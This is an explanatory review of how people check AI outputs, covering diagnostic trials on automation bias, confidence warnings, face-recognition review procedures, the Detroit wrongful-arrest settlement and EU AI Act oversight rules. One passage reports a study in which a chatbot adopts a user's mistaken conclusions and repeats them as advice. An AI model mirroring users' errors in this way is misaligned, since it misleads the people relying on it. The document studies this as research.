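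An earlier American trial found almost no benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). The Lahore doctors' training may not explain their much larger gain, because the American doctors scored 74% without any AI and so had far less room to improve, and the two trials used different models. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their trial may have prompted the model poorly and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

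### Advice with planted errors

The Lahore researchers tested whether trained doctors would notice bad advice from an AI. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training, each diagnosed six vignettes and could open a recommendation from GPT-4o for each one. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

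Doctors in the trial could choose whether to use the AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups consulted it. The results below come from the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
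|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Top diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Even the low end of the interval, about 8 points, would matter in a hospital. The scoring rules may explain why the score for the top diagnosis fell more than the overall score. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for each plausible diagnosis on a list of three, for the evidence they cited and for sensible next steps. A doctor who put the AI's wrong answer first could still earn credit for listing the right one second.

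The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, three of which had correct advice in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. If the roughly 30% of doctors who never consulted the AI also lost nothing, the loss among those who did was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that the average may greatly understate the effect of incorrect advice on doctors who consulted the AI.

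However, some of this loss may not come from misplaced trust. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice. A doctor who spots the error and rejects the recommendation must work out the case alone, and may still score below a colleague who received the correct answer. Suppose doctors score 85% on a case with correct advice and 57% with flawed advice. If they would have scored 60% unaided, the flawed advice lowered their score by only 3 points, and the other 25 points of the gap come from not having correct advice. If they would have scored 80% unaided, the flawed advice lowered their score by 23 points.

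*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 111 medical students, did include a group without AI explanations. Compared with having no explanation, misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve them. The students' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right. Students are easier to mislead than doctors, but this result makes it more likely that the Lahore doctors also lost points because they believed the errors.

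### A warning on each recommendation

The Lahore researchers next tried to help doctors while they looked at a case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors. All the doctors could consult the recommendations, but only one of the two groups saw warnings with them.

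The warning had two parts. The first was a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a percentage and a traffic light showing how far to trust its recommendation in that particular case.

LUMS's registry entry for the trial explains how the light worked. Three AI models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings. An average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy produced a red light, a higher average short of 100% produced orange, and only a full 100% produced green. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, the lights would look like this (all the numbers are invented):

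| Three confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50% | 70% | Red |
| 100%, 95%, 90% | 95% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The rating models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so only two of them were independent of the model that wrote the recommendations. Orange also covers a wide range, from barely better than usual to almost unanimous.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real, but it could be anything from trivial to about as large as the harm in the planted-error trial. The two trials used different models, and the later one had no group with error-free advice, so one cannot conclude that warnings undo half of that harm. Qazi and colleagues also tested both parts of the warning together, so the general reminder may account for some of the benefit.

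### When the warning is wrong

A case-specific warning may show orange or green for a wrong recommendation. This looks like a second opinion in the recommendation's favour, so the doctor may check less carefully than with no light at all. The warning may also show red for a correct recommendation, and the doctor may then waste time on it or abandon the right diagnosis.

The 7.6-point figure combines all six cases, so readers cannot tell from it how doctors performed when the light was misleading. The researchers had planned to compare the effect across the three colours. A more useful breakdown would also separate correct from incorrect recommendations within each colour.

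Planted errors may also make this kind of warning seem more effective than it is. When researchers alter a recommendation, the models rate a mistake that perhaps none of them would have made. In ordinary use, the mistake would be ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1 might be as confident in it when rating it as when writing it. Models from other companies could make the same mistake if they were trained on similar material. The audio warning in the hiring example from Gaube and colleagues is less affected because it doesn't rely on another model's judgment of the applicant.

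False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones:

| | Half of recommendations wrong, as in the trial | 5% of recommendations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendations** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Red lights on wrong ones** | 400 | 40 |
| **Red lights on correct ones** | 100 | 190 |
| **Share of red lights that are justified** | 80% | 17% |

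A doctor in the trial would have had good reason to take a red light seriously, but in the second situation about five red lights in six would be false alarms, and a doctor might start to ignore them. Before using warnings like these, an organisation should test them on the tool's real mistakes, at roughly the rate those mistakes occur.

### Why the trials do not measure training

The researchers randomly varied access to GPT-4o in the first trial, the quality of its advice in the second, and the presence of a warning in the third. Every doctor in all three trials had training, so none of these comparisons measures the effect of training.

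LUMS nevertheless concludes from the first trial that training in how to evaluate AI outputs is essential for safe adoption. That may well be true, but the trial doesn't establish it, because untrained doctors with GPT-4o might also have scored 71%. The planted-error trial doesn't show that training is useless either. Doctors with 20 hours of training still lost 14 points when given bad advice, but untrained doctors might have lost 25. The amount of training in the first trial is also not entirely clear. LUMS reports 20 hours, while the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), required at least 10.

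The trials were also small, with 174 participants in total. All the cases were on paper, so doctors could not examine the patient or ask another question, and a wrong answer could not harm anyone. Doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes per case, which many busy clinics could not offer. Qazi expects the first trial's findings to apply in other countries with similar shortages of specialists, but says researchers still need to repeat the work with other AI models.

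The high rate of planted errors could also have made the doctors more suspicious, since someone who catches one bad recommendation may doubt the next few. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. Doctors might therefore miss a larger share of errors in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, than they did in the trials.

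### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues compared trained and untrained people, but could not assign the training at random. The trained group was 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where everyone learns about AI and making decisions with it. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

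Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using the rounds with AI advice in which participants could see every feature they needed.

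| | Cadets (2025) | Public (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% of rounds | 9.0% of rounds |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 44.4% of rounds | 45.1% of rounds |

These percentages are shares of all the rounds in the analysis. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences.

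Training may explain the gap, but skill at the task may too. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Cadets may have resisted the AI more often because they could see it was wrong. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The same analysis gives little evidence that knowing about AI keeps people from following wrong advice. Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but scores on the index did not predict who would follow such advice. The index covers things like programming experience, not practice in checking recommendations, so more specific training might still help. The cadets were also more often men (72%, compared with 43% of the public) and took part three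 years later, when AI tools were far more common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

### Were the cadets any readier to accept good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were just as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. If so, whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them use good advice.

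The number of rounds casts some doubt on this. The researchers say they analyzed rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 rounds with any AI advice. The analysis includes 516 rounds, so it appears to include some in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

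If that is what happened, 44% greatly overstates the cadets' reluctance, and the comparison with the public is unreliable. Cadets were probably right more often than the public at the start, so more of their supposed rejections would have been harmless. They may have been more willing than the public to accept correct advice that contradicted them.

The cadets did pay more attention than the public to information about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they heard that it was still being tested. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' habit seems sensible, and the general reminder in the Lahore warning relies on it, but it helps only if the claims about a tool's reliability are true. In this experiment the researchers made both kinds of adviser right equally often, so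 the habit could not have made the cadets more accurate.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public. When an AI labelled something wrongly and gave no explanation, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the public about 76%. The gap could again come from skill, since tutors know more about tutoring, rather than from anything they had learned about AI.

### Studies that vary the training itself

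A better test would be to train some people and not others, then give both groups the same mix of good and bad advice. The few recent studies like this mostly involve students or the general public, and their results are mixed.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that teaching AI literacy improved how students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, who found that a short AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. The second result is more relevant to reviewers, whose job is to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

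Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied how a chatbot can adopt a user's mistake and repeat it as advice. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts made the chatbot less likely to mirror their incorrect rankings directly. But users' errors still spread into its answers, which made their final work worse. A reviewer who tells a chatbot what conclusion to expect before asking for its opinion could have the same problem, even after training.

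Courses can also raise people's scores on AI literacy without showing that they catch more errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of an LLM in training. Afterwards they rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The experiment was about resisting persuasion and didn't directly test reviewing, but an employer that judged a course by a final questionnaire would probably have called this one a success.

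Medical schools have begun to try training that is closer to a reviewer's job. The pilot in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by diagnostic exercises with a chatbot. The students still could not reliably tell whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful. As in Lahore, there was no untaught group for comparison, so the teaching may have helped somewhat, though not enough.

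No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professional reviewers to training or no training and then counted the errors they caught. An employer with enough reviewers could run a simple version at little extra cost. If it has to train 60 people anyway, it could train 30 of them first, chosen at random, and then test all 60 on the same files before training the rest. The files would mix seeded errors with outputs known to be correct. Some errors should be of kinds the course did not cover. Otherwise the trained group might do better only because it had learned which mistakes to expect.

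## Checking a computer's face match: a field with an established method

The doctors in the Lahore trials had taken a course but had no standard procedure for checking an AI's answer. Forensic examiners have one for checking a computer's face match. Their answers are also easier to test, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't.

### What the reviewer has to decide

A face search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software compares it with a database, perhaps of mugshots or driving licence photographs, and returns a candidate list of the faces it scores as most similar. A reviewer then decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe image.

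Often none of the candidates is the right person. If the police have never photographed the thief, every face on a list of mugshots belongs to someone else, however good the resemblance. A reviewer can miss the right person, pick the wrong candidate when the right one is also on the list, or pick somebody when the right person isn't on it. The last two mistakes can lead the police to an innocent person.

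Large databases make the decision harder because software can find strangers in them who look remarkably alike. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) used lists of eight faces that commercial software had picked from over a million Australian passport photographs. In a benchmark with 1.6 million mugshots, the same software put the right person among its top eight about 90% of the time, but the benchmark did not test whether people would then pick that person out.

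### From a quick look to a written comparison

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that many agencies don't require training for people who run these searches. Some have no procedure either. In February 2026, Milwaukee's police admitted to the city's Fire and Police Commission that they were still using face recognition, and they stopped the next day. They had no internal procedures for it, according to *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026). Without procedures, an officer might glance from a blurry still to the first candidate, decide it is the same man and pass on his name, and nobody could later tell what the officer had compared.

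Forensic examiners make a morphological comparison, which means comparing the faces one feature at a time. They work from a standard list of features and descriptive terms published by the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), an international body of researchers and practitioners. The review *Forensic Facial Comparison* (2021) fits the list into a sequence called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification:

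1. The examiner decides whether the images are good enough to use and notes which features are visible.
2. The examiner compares each feature on the list and records similarities, differences and anything hidden.
3. The examiner weighs these findings and states a graded conclusion.
4. A second examiner repeats the comparison, ideally without knowing the first one's conclusion.

An invented record shows what this adds to a quick look:

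| Feature | Shop camera | Candidate's photograph | Examiner's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Face shape** | Broad | Broad | Similar, but common |
| **Nose** | Wide | Wide | Similar, though a close camera can distort a nose |
| **Left ear** | Lobe joins the cheek | Lobe hangs free | Different, and the angle doesn't explain it |
| **Forehead** | Hidden by a cap | Visible | No comparison possible |

An officer in a hurry might notice only the broad face and the wide nose. The examiner also has to account for the ear, and a supervisor can see if nobody compared the foreheads.

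One common scale for the conclusion runs from +3, strong support for the same person, to −3, strong support for different people. The examiner here might choose −2. A detective who receives a +1 knows that the evidence is weak, which the word "match" would hide. The exact wording is still open to debate, and a 2026 paper asks in its title, *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*

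### Why the second examiner should not know the first result

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) lists other experts' earlier decisions among the factors that may bias a person comparing faces. Suppose examiners wrongly accept one lookalike in ten. If a second examiner judged every case independently, both would accept one lookalike in a hundred. If half of the second examiners knew the first examiner's result and simply endorsed it, both would accept 5.5 in a hundred. The real rate would probably be higher than one in a hundred even if the second examiner never knew the first result, because a face that fools one examiner is more likely to fool another.

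Leaving the first examiner's conclusion off the form may not be enough to hide it. Second examiners who receive only proposed matches can guess what it was, so a laboratory would have to also send them some rejected candidates.

A second check also means that more true matches are missed, whether the check comes from a laboratory's own method or from the EU's rule that two people confirm certain biometric matches. If each examiner accepts 80% of true matches and they judge independently, both will accept only 64%. That loss seems reasonable when a false match can put someone in jail.

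### Passport staff, examiners and super-recognisers

The best-known tests of people who do this work are several years old. In White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, Australian passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. The officers were no better than students at matching faces. Some officers were very accurate, but neither experience nor training explained the difference.

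The 2015 study used candidate lists like those the passport office's staff checked every day. Each participant saw 180 lists for up to 18 seconds each, and half of the lists included the right person.

| Group | People | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist facial examiners** | 7 | 69% |
| **Passport staff with limited training** | 24 | 48% |
| **Untrained students and members of the public** | 48 | 48% |

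A participant who rejected every list would have scored 50%, slightly more than the ordinary passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed the right person about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong picks is the more useful skill in police work, where a wrong pick can lead to an arrest.

Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and their scores were not linked to their years in the job. The test conditions also differed from real work. Examiners had 18 seconds per list, too little to complete a written comparison, so the test measured their skill more than their procedure. Matches are also much rarer in real work. If one application in 400 is fraudulent, an estimate that White and colleagues cite, someone who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraud about once every seven working days, and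 might be more likely to miss it.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared a wider range of people. According to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), the examiners wrote forensic reports for courts, while "reviewers" made quicker decisions, for example on visa applications. Super-recognisers had a natural gift for recognising faces. All three groups were more accurate than fingerprint examiners and students, although Phillips and colleagues again found wide differences between individuals.

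The reviewers in this study beat the students, unlike the passport staff three years earlier, so job title is a poor guide to skill. Part of the professionals' lead may be explained by the fact that examiners and reviewers used professional tools in their own laboratories, while students used a fixed computer interface.

### What training courses achieved

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019), Towler, Kemp and colleagues reviewed 11 courses for police, passport and border staff and tested four of them. Participants judged pairs of photographs before and after their course, and a control group took other training.

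| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Two online courses, one hour each** | 60 students | None on three tests |
| **Half a day, in person** | 204 Australian government staff | None on three tests |
| **Three days, in person** | 32 UK police staff | Small gains on two tests, none on realistic casework |

After the three-day course, trainees got 72% of the casework pairs right, while controls without useful training got 71%. On the half-day course, 93% of staff believed they had improved, compared with 31% of their control group, who had taken a course in conflict resolution. A course like this could do harm by raising people's confidence without improving their skill. Fewer than half of the 11 courses told trainees that the task is difficult.

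Only the online trial assigned people to groups at random. The controls for the longer courses were online workers or students, who may have had different reasons to try hard than the trainees did. But a large benefit would probably have shown up among 204 trainees, and more recent work hasn't overturned the finding. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing improvements of around 6% at best, and sometimes none.

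All 11 courses taught people to compare features, but trainees did not have to complete a feature list for each pair, justify a graded conclusion or pass their work to a second examiner. Towler and colleagues tested whether hearing about the forensic method makes people more accurate, rather than whether requiring them to follow it does. Their results therefore do not necessarily count against the method itself.

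### Apprenticeship, talent and the method itself

Since short courses do so little, examiners may owe their skill to a long apprenticeship instead. Examiners work beside senior colleagues who correct them, while reviewers typically get a course lasting between one hour and five days, according to *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021). Towler and colleagues cite an experiment by Dowsett and Burton in which weak performers were more accurate in later tests after working alongside strong ones. That supports mentoring, but none of these studies followed new examiners through years of training.

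Examiners may also have already been good at recognising faces and chosen the job for that reason. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers got 76% of candidate lists right, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be due to chance. Talent alone can evidently produce high scores, so testing job applicants looks more worthwhile than sending everyone on a half-day course.

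Talent doesn't explain everything about examiners, though. Turning faces upside down harms their accuracy less than other people's, which suggests they have learned to rely on separate features. The three-day course did not produce this change. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used all seven points of the scale and agreed with one another more, while super-recognisers leaned towards highly confident answers. A shared method may therefore improve consistency more than accuracy. This is only a plausible reading, because examiners also share their training and workplace habits.

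Some direct evidence supports comparing features. Towler and colleagues report that this made novices more accurate in earlier experiments. *Forensic Facial Comparison* describes tests that support the FISWG list, but says that researchers still need to repeat them with women and with people wearing make-up or face masks.

In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) studied how 27 US specialists use facial features. The specialists saw photographs of two similar-looking people and a covered third photograph of one of them. They uncovered the third photograph one feature at a time and lost points for uncovering more than one. Those who could choose the feature made 76% of their decisions after seeing only one, usually the ears. Decisions based on ears alone were right 93% of the time. Decisions based on foreheads alone were about as accurate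 in a much smaller number of trials, but specialists rarely chose foreheads.

This is a decent argument for a written list, since even specialists may overlook useful features. It could also support a shorter list for fast work, as Hahn and colleagues suggest. I would be cautious about that, because one of the two people in their test was always the right answer. A candidate list may not include the right person, so a reviewer who relies on the first convincing feature, such as an ear, may choose a stranger.

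*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports a cheaper way to improve face matching, which is to combine several decisions by the same person about the same pair. This probably averages out some of the variation in a person's judgement from one occasion to the next, though it can't correct a mistake the person makes every time.

### Live matches on London streets

London's Metropolitan Police tested a faster kind of face matching between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by, and the software raised an alert when a face scored at least 0.55 for similarity to someone on a watchlist. An officer in a control room, often a van, was supposed to compare the two images and decide whether the match was credible. If it was, officers on the street would stop the person and check their identity. University of Essex researchers observed the last six of the ten deployments, which Fussey and Murray (2019)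 describe in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts in the analysis and tried to stop 26 people, 4 of whom they lost in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 8 had been correctly matched to the watchlist and 14 had not.

Officers accepted the first seven alerts, although only one was right. After that they rejected 16 of 35 alerts, and 7 of the 15 people they stopped were correct matches. Experience may have made them more willing to disagree with the software, but the watchlists and locations also changed. Early briefings told officers that human judgement was critical, but one undermined that message by describing the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded".

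The procedure changed from one deployment to the next. Control room staff sometimes sent officers on the street a description while they were still deciding on a match, and each time this led to an attempted stop. At the last deployment, officers in the van adopted a rule that they would intervene if they disagreed. Street officers also received the alerts directly on handheld devices. They often overruled control room staff who rejected a match, but never those who accepted one.

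A second reviewer under this arrangement made a stop more likely, the reverse of the effect in forensic verification. Suppose two officers each wrongly accept 40% of false alerts, independently. They will stop 16% of the people wrongly flagged if both must agree, and 64% if either can order a stop. An organisation that adds a second reviewer therefore has to say what happens when the two disagree.

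Street officers were sometimes right to overrule the staff in the van. They made the decisive choice in at least five stops at the last deployment, and two of those led to the arrest of a wanted person. A forensic comparison would also take far too long when the person is walking away. Still, the report's log suggests that the police should have looked more closely at alerts with low similarity scores. It gives scores for 17 stops. All six alerts above 0.60 were correct, compared with two of the eleven at or below it, though 17 stops are too few to justify adopting 0.60 as a threshold.

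Fussey and Murray criticised the inconsistency and what they called a "presumption to intervene". The Metropolitan Police saw a draft and chose not to use its right of reply.

### Robert Williams and the checks that failed

In Detroit, face recognition software wrongly linked Robert Williams's driving licence photograph to security video of a shoplifter. Police arrested him and held him for 30 hours. He sued in April 2021, and the city later agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures, as Ed White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

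Several people could have caught the software's mistake. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that his lawsuit alleged a detective misled the magistrate by leaving important facts out of the warrant application. The lawsuit also alleged that the city had no policy on face recognition when it ran the search and had not trained its officers in the dangers. The police told Michigan Public that general policies on technology had guided officers at the time of the arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

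Witness lineups were another weak point. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that every wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit resulted from a lineup based only on a face match. Such a lineup isn't independent confirmation, because the software has already picked someone who resembles the culprit. If an innocent suspect stands with five other people, a witness choosing at random would pick him one time in six, but a witness looking for the closest resemblance would pick him much more often.

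### What Detroit's police agreed to do

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) sets out the settlement, which commits the police to a detailed procedure that the court can enforce until June 2028. The settlement is not an admission of liability.

Before a search, an examiner fills in a form on the crime, the suspect's role and the quality of the image, and must refuse an unsuitable request. The police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify. If the examiner finds a possible match, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve it.

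The examiner's report to the detective must warn that the result is not an identification. It must include the original image and any edited version, list anything that makes the result less reliable, and state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. For example, if the database holds six photographs of a man and the software returned only one of them as similar, the resemblance may come from the angle or lighting in that picture.

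Detectives then need other reliable evidence and written approval from two commanding officers before they can make an arrest. A face match and a lineup identification together are not enough evidence. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is independent evidence against the suspect. The officer who runs the lineup must not know which person is the suspect, and only a witness who saw the culprit in person may take part.

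The agreement is therefore strict about blinding the lineup, but it does not require the second examiner to work blind. The form lists a "peer reviewer" but does not specify what that person may see first. If the reviewer receives a finished report with a colleague's name on it, only one of the three people who sign may have made a real comparison, while the other two simply endorsed it.

Detectives in precincts that use face recognition had to receive training within a year. They learn how a search works, how image quality affects it, how to read the examiner's report and why a lead is not an identification. They also learn that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin. New detectives get similar training, and all sworn officers go over the rules every year.

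This training teaches detectives how much weight to give a lead. It leaves face comparison to specialists instead of trying to make detectives good at it, which seems wise given the results from Towler and colleagues. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) says those specialists receive training from the FBI, whose courses follow the FISWG guidance.

### Evidence of compliance

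Detroit police ran 100 face searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The limit on types of crime probably doesn't explain the fall, since Biometric Update says the limit dates from a 2019 policy. The new forms and approvals may have discouraged detectives from requesting searches, much as extra typing discouraged people from rejecting figures in the emissions experiment.

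Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but they don't show that examiners compare faces more carefully. Nine searches produced only one lead, which suggests that examiners are willing to return no lead, but poor images could also explain the result.

The settlement also required the police to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches going back to 2017, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary. There appears to be no public figure for how many detectives finished their training on time, or for how often a second examiner has refused to sign.

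## What the law requires of reviewers and their training

To settle a lawsuit, Detroit's police agreed to a detailed procedure for face matches. Most organisations have only general rules to work from. The table compares the rules in four places.

| | What a reviewer must know | What a reviewer must be able to do | What the organisation must record | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
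| **EU AI Act** | The system's abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, and the risk of automation bias | Disregard, override or reverse an output | The system's automatic logs | No rule |
| **UK data protection law** | The ICO expects an understanding of the system's outputs, limits and risks | Change the decision | The ICO expects a record of how the person did the review | No rule |
| **California's privacy regulations** | How to interpret and use the output | Make or change the decision | Nothing in the definition of human involvement | No rule |
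| **Canada's federal directive** | How the system works, with more training where decisions have more impact | Make the final decision, if the impact is high | The system's decisions | No rule |

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools that score job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, a provider must supply a system that enables reviewers to:

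- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

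Suppose an employer buys the interview tool that gave a strong applicant a score of 41 because of a cheap microphone. The provider would have to make clear that poor audio can lower a score, and let the manager disregard the score. The employer would have to choose a manager who can use that information and has the authority to invite the applicant anyway. The Act doesn't define the "support" that the manager must have, but it plausibly includes time. If so, an employer that gives one manager 10,000 applications and a few weeks may be breaking the rule, even if it trained the manager well.

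The provision on automation bias is weaker. Reviewers must be able to stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not protect them from it. The Lahore doctors had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the AI's advice contained errors. The duty also falls on the provider, although the deployer controls the workload and targets that encourage careless acceptance. A provider could put a warning on every screen while the deployer rewards managers for closing files quickly.

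Neither article specifies training hours, a syllabus or a test, and deployers may organise oversight as they like within the provider's instructions. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A log might show a score of 41 and the manager's click on "reject", but Article 26 doesn't require the manager to record a reason.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face from a camera. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify these people.

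Neither Article 14 nor Detroit's settlement specifies whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion, so it is unclear how separate the two checks have to be.

EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. A double check isn't always practical with live cameras, but a false match in these uses can lead to an arrest. When police search recorded footage, they still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output, and they must document each use in the police file.

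### What happened to the AI literacy duty

Article 4 has applied to all AI systems, high-risk or not, since February 2025. The 2024 version, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who operate and use their systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on July 24, replaced this wording. Companies must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

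The old text asked only for a company's best effort to ensure sufficient literacy, and the amendment removed the level that the effort had to aim at. Companies still have the duty, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to pass to governments. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, instead calls the change a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort, and summarises the old rule as a duty to ensure sufficient literacy. The preamble to the amending regulation describes the old rule in similar terms.

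For example, an employer might show its reviewers a one-hour video and find that half of them still can't explain what the tool's score means. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether the employer had done its best to bring them to a sufficient level. The employer has a better answer under the new wording, because the video arguably supported their development.

The legislators reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones. That concern is fair for a shop that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but the old text already required companies to take account of their staff's knowledge and the context of use, so a small shop never needed the same training as a bank.

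For reviewers of high-risk systems, Article 26 matters more than Article 4, and the amendment did not change it. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to competent people, and an employer can't claim to have done so if half of its reviewers don't understand the system's score. The weakening of Article 4 therefore matters most for tools outside the high-risk category, and for high-risk tools until Article 26 applies.

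In *AI literacy*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) confirms that companies need no standard course or certificate. It still recommends that they record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who attended, and regularly evaluate whether it met its objectives. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can be a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

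### Later dates for the high-risk rules

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring, from August 2, 2026. The amending regulation postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, the date is now August 2, 2028. The European Union says it postponed these dates because of delays to technical standards and national authorities.

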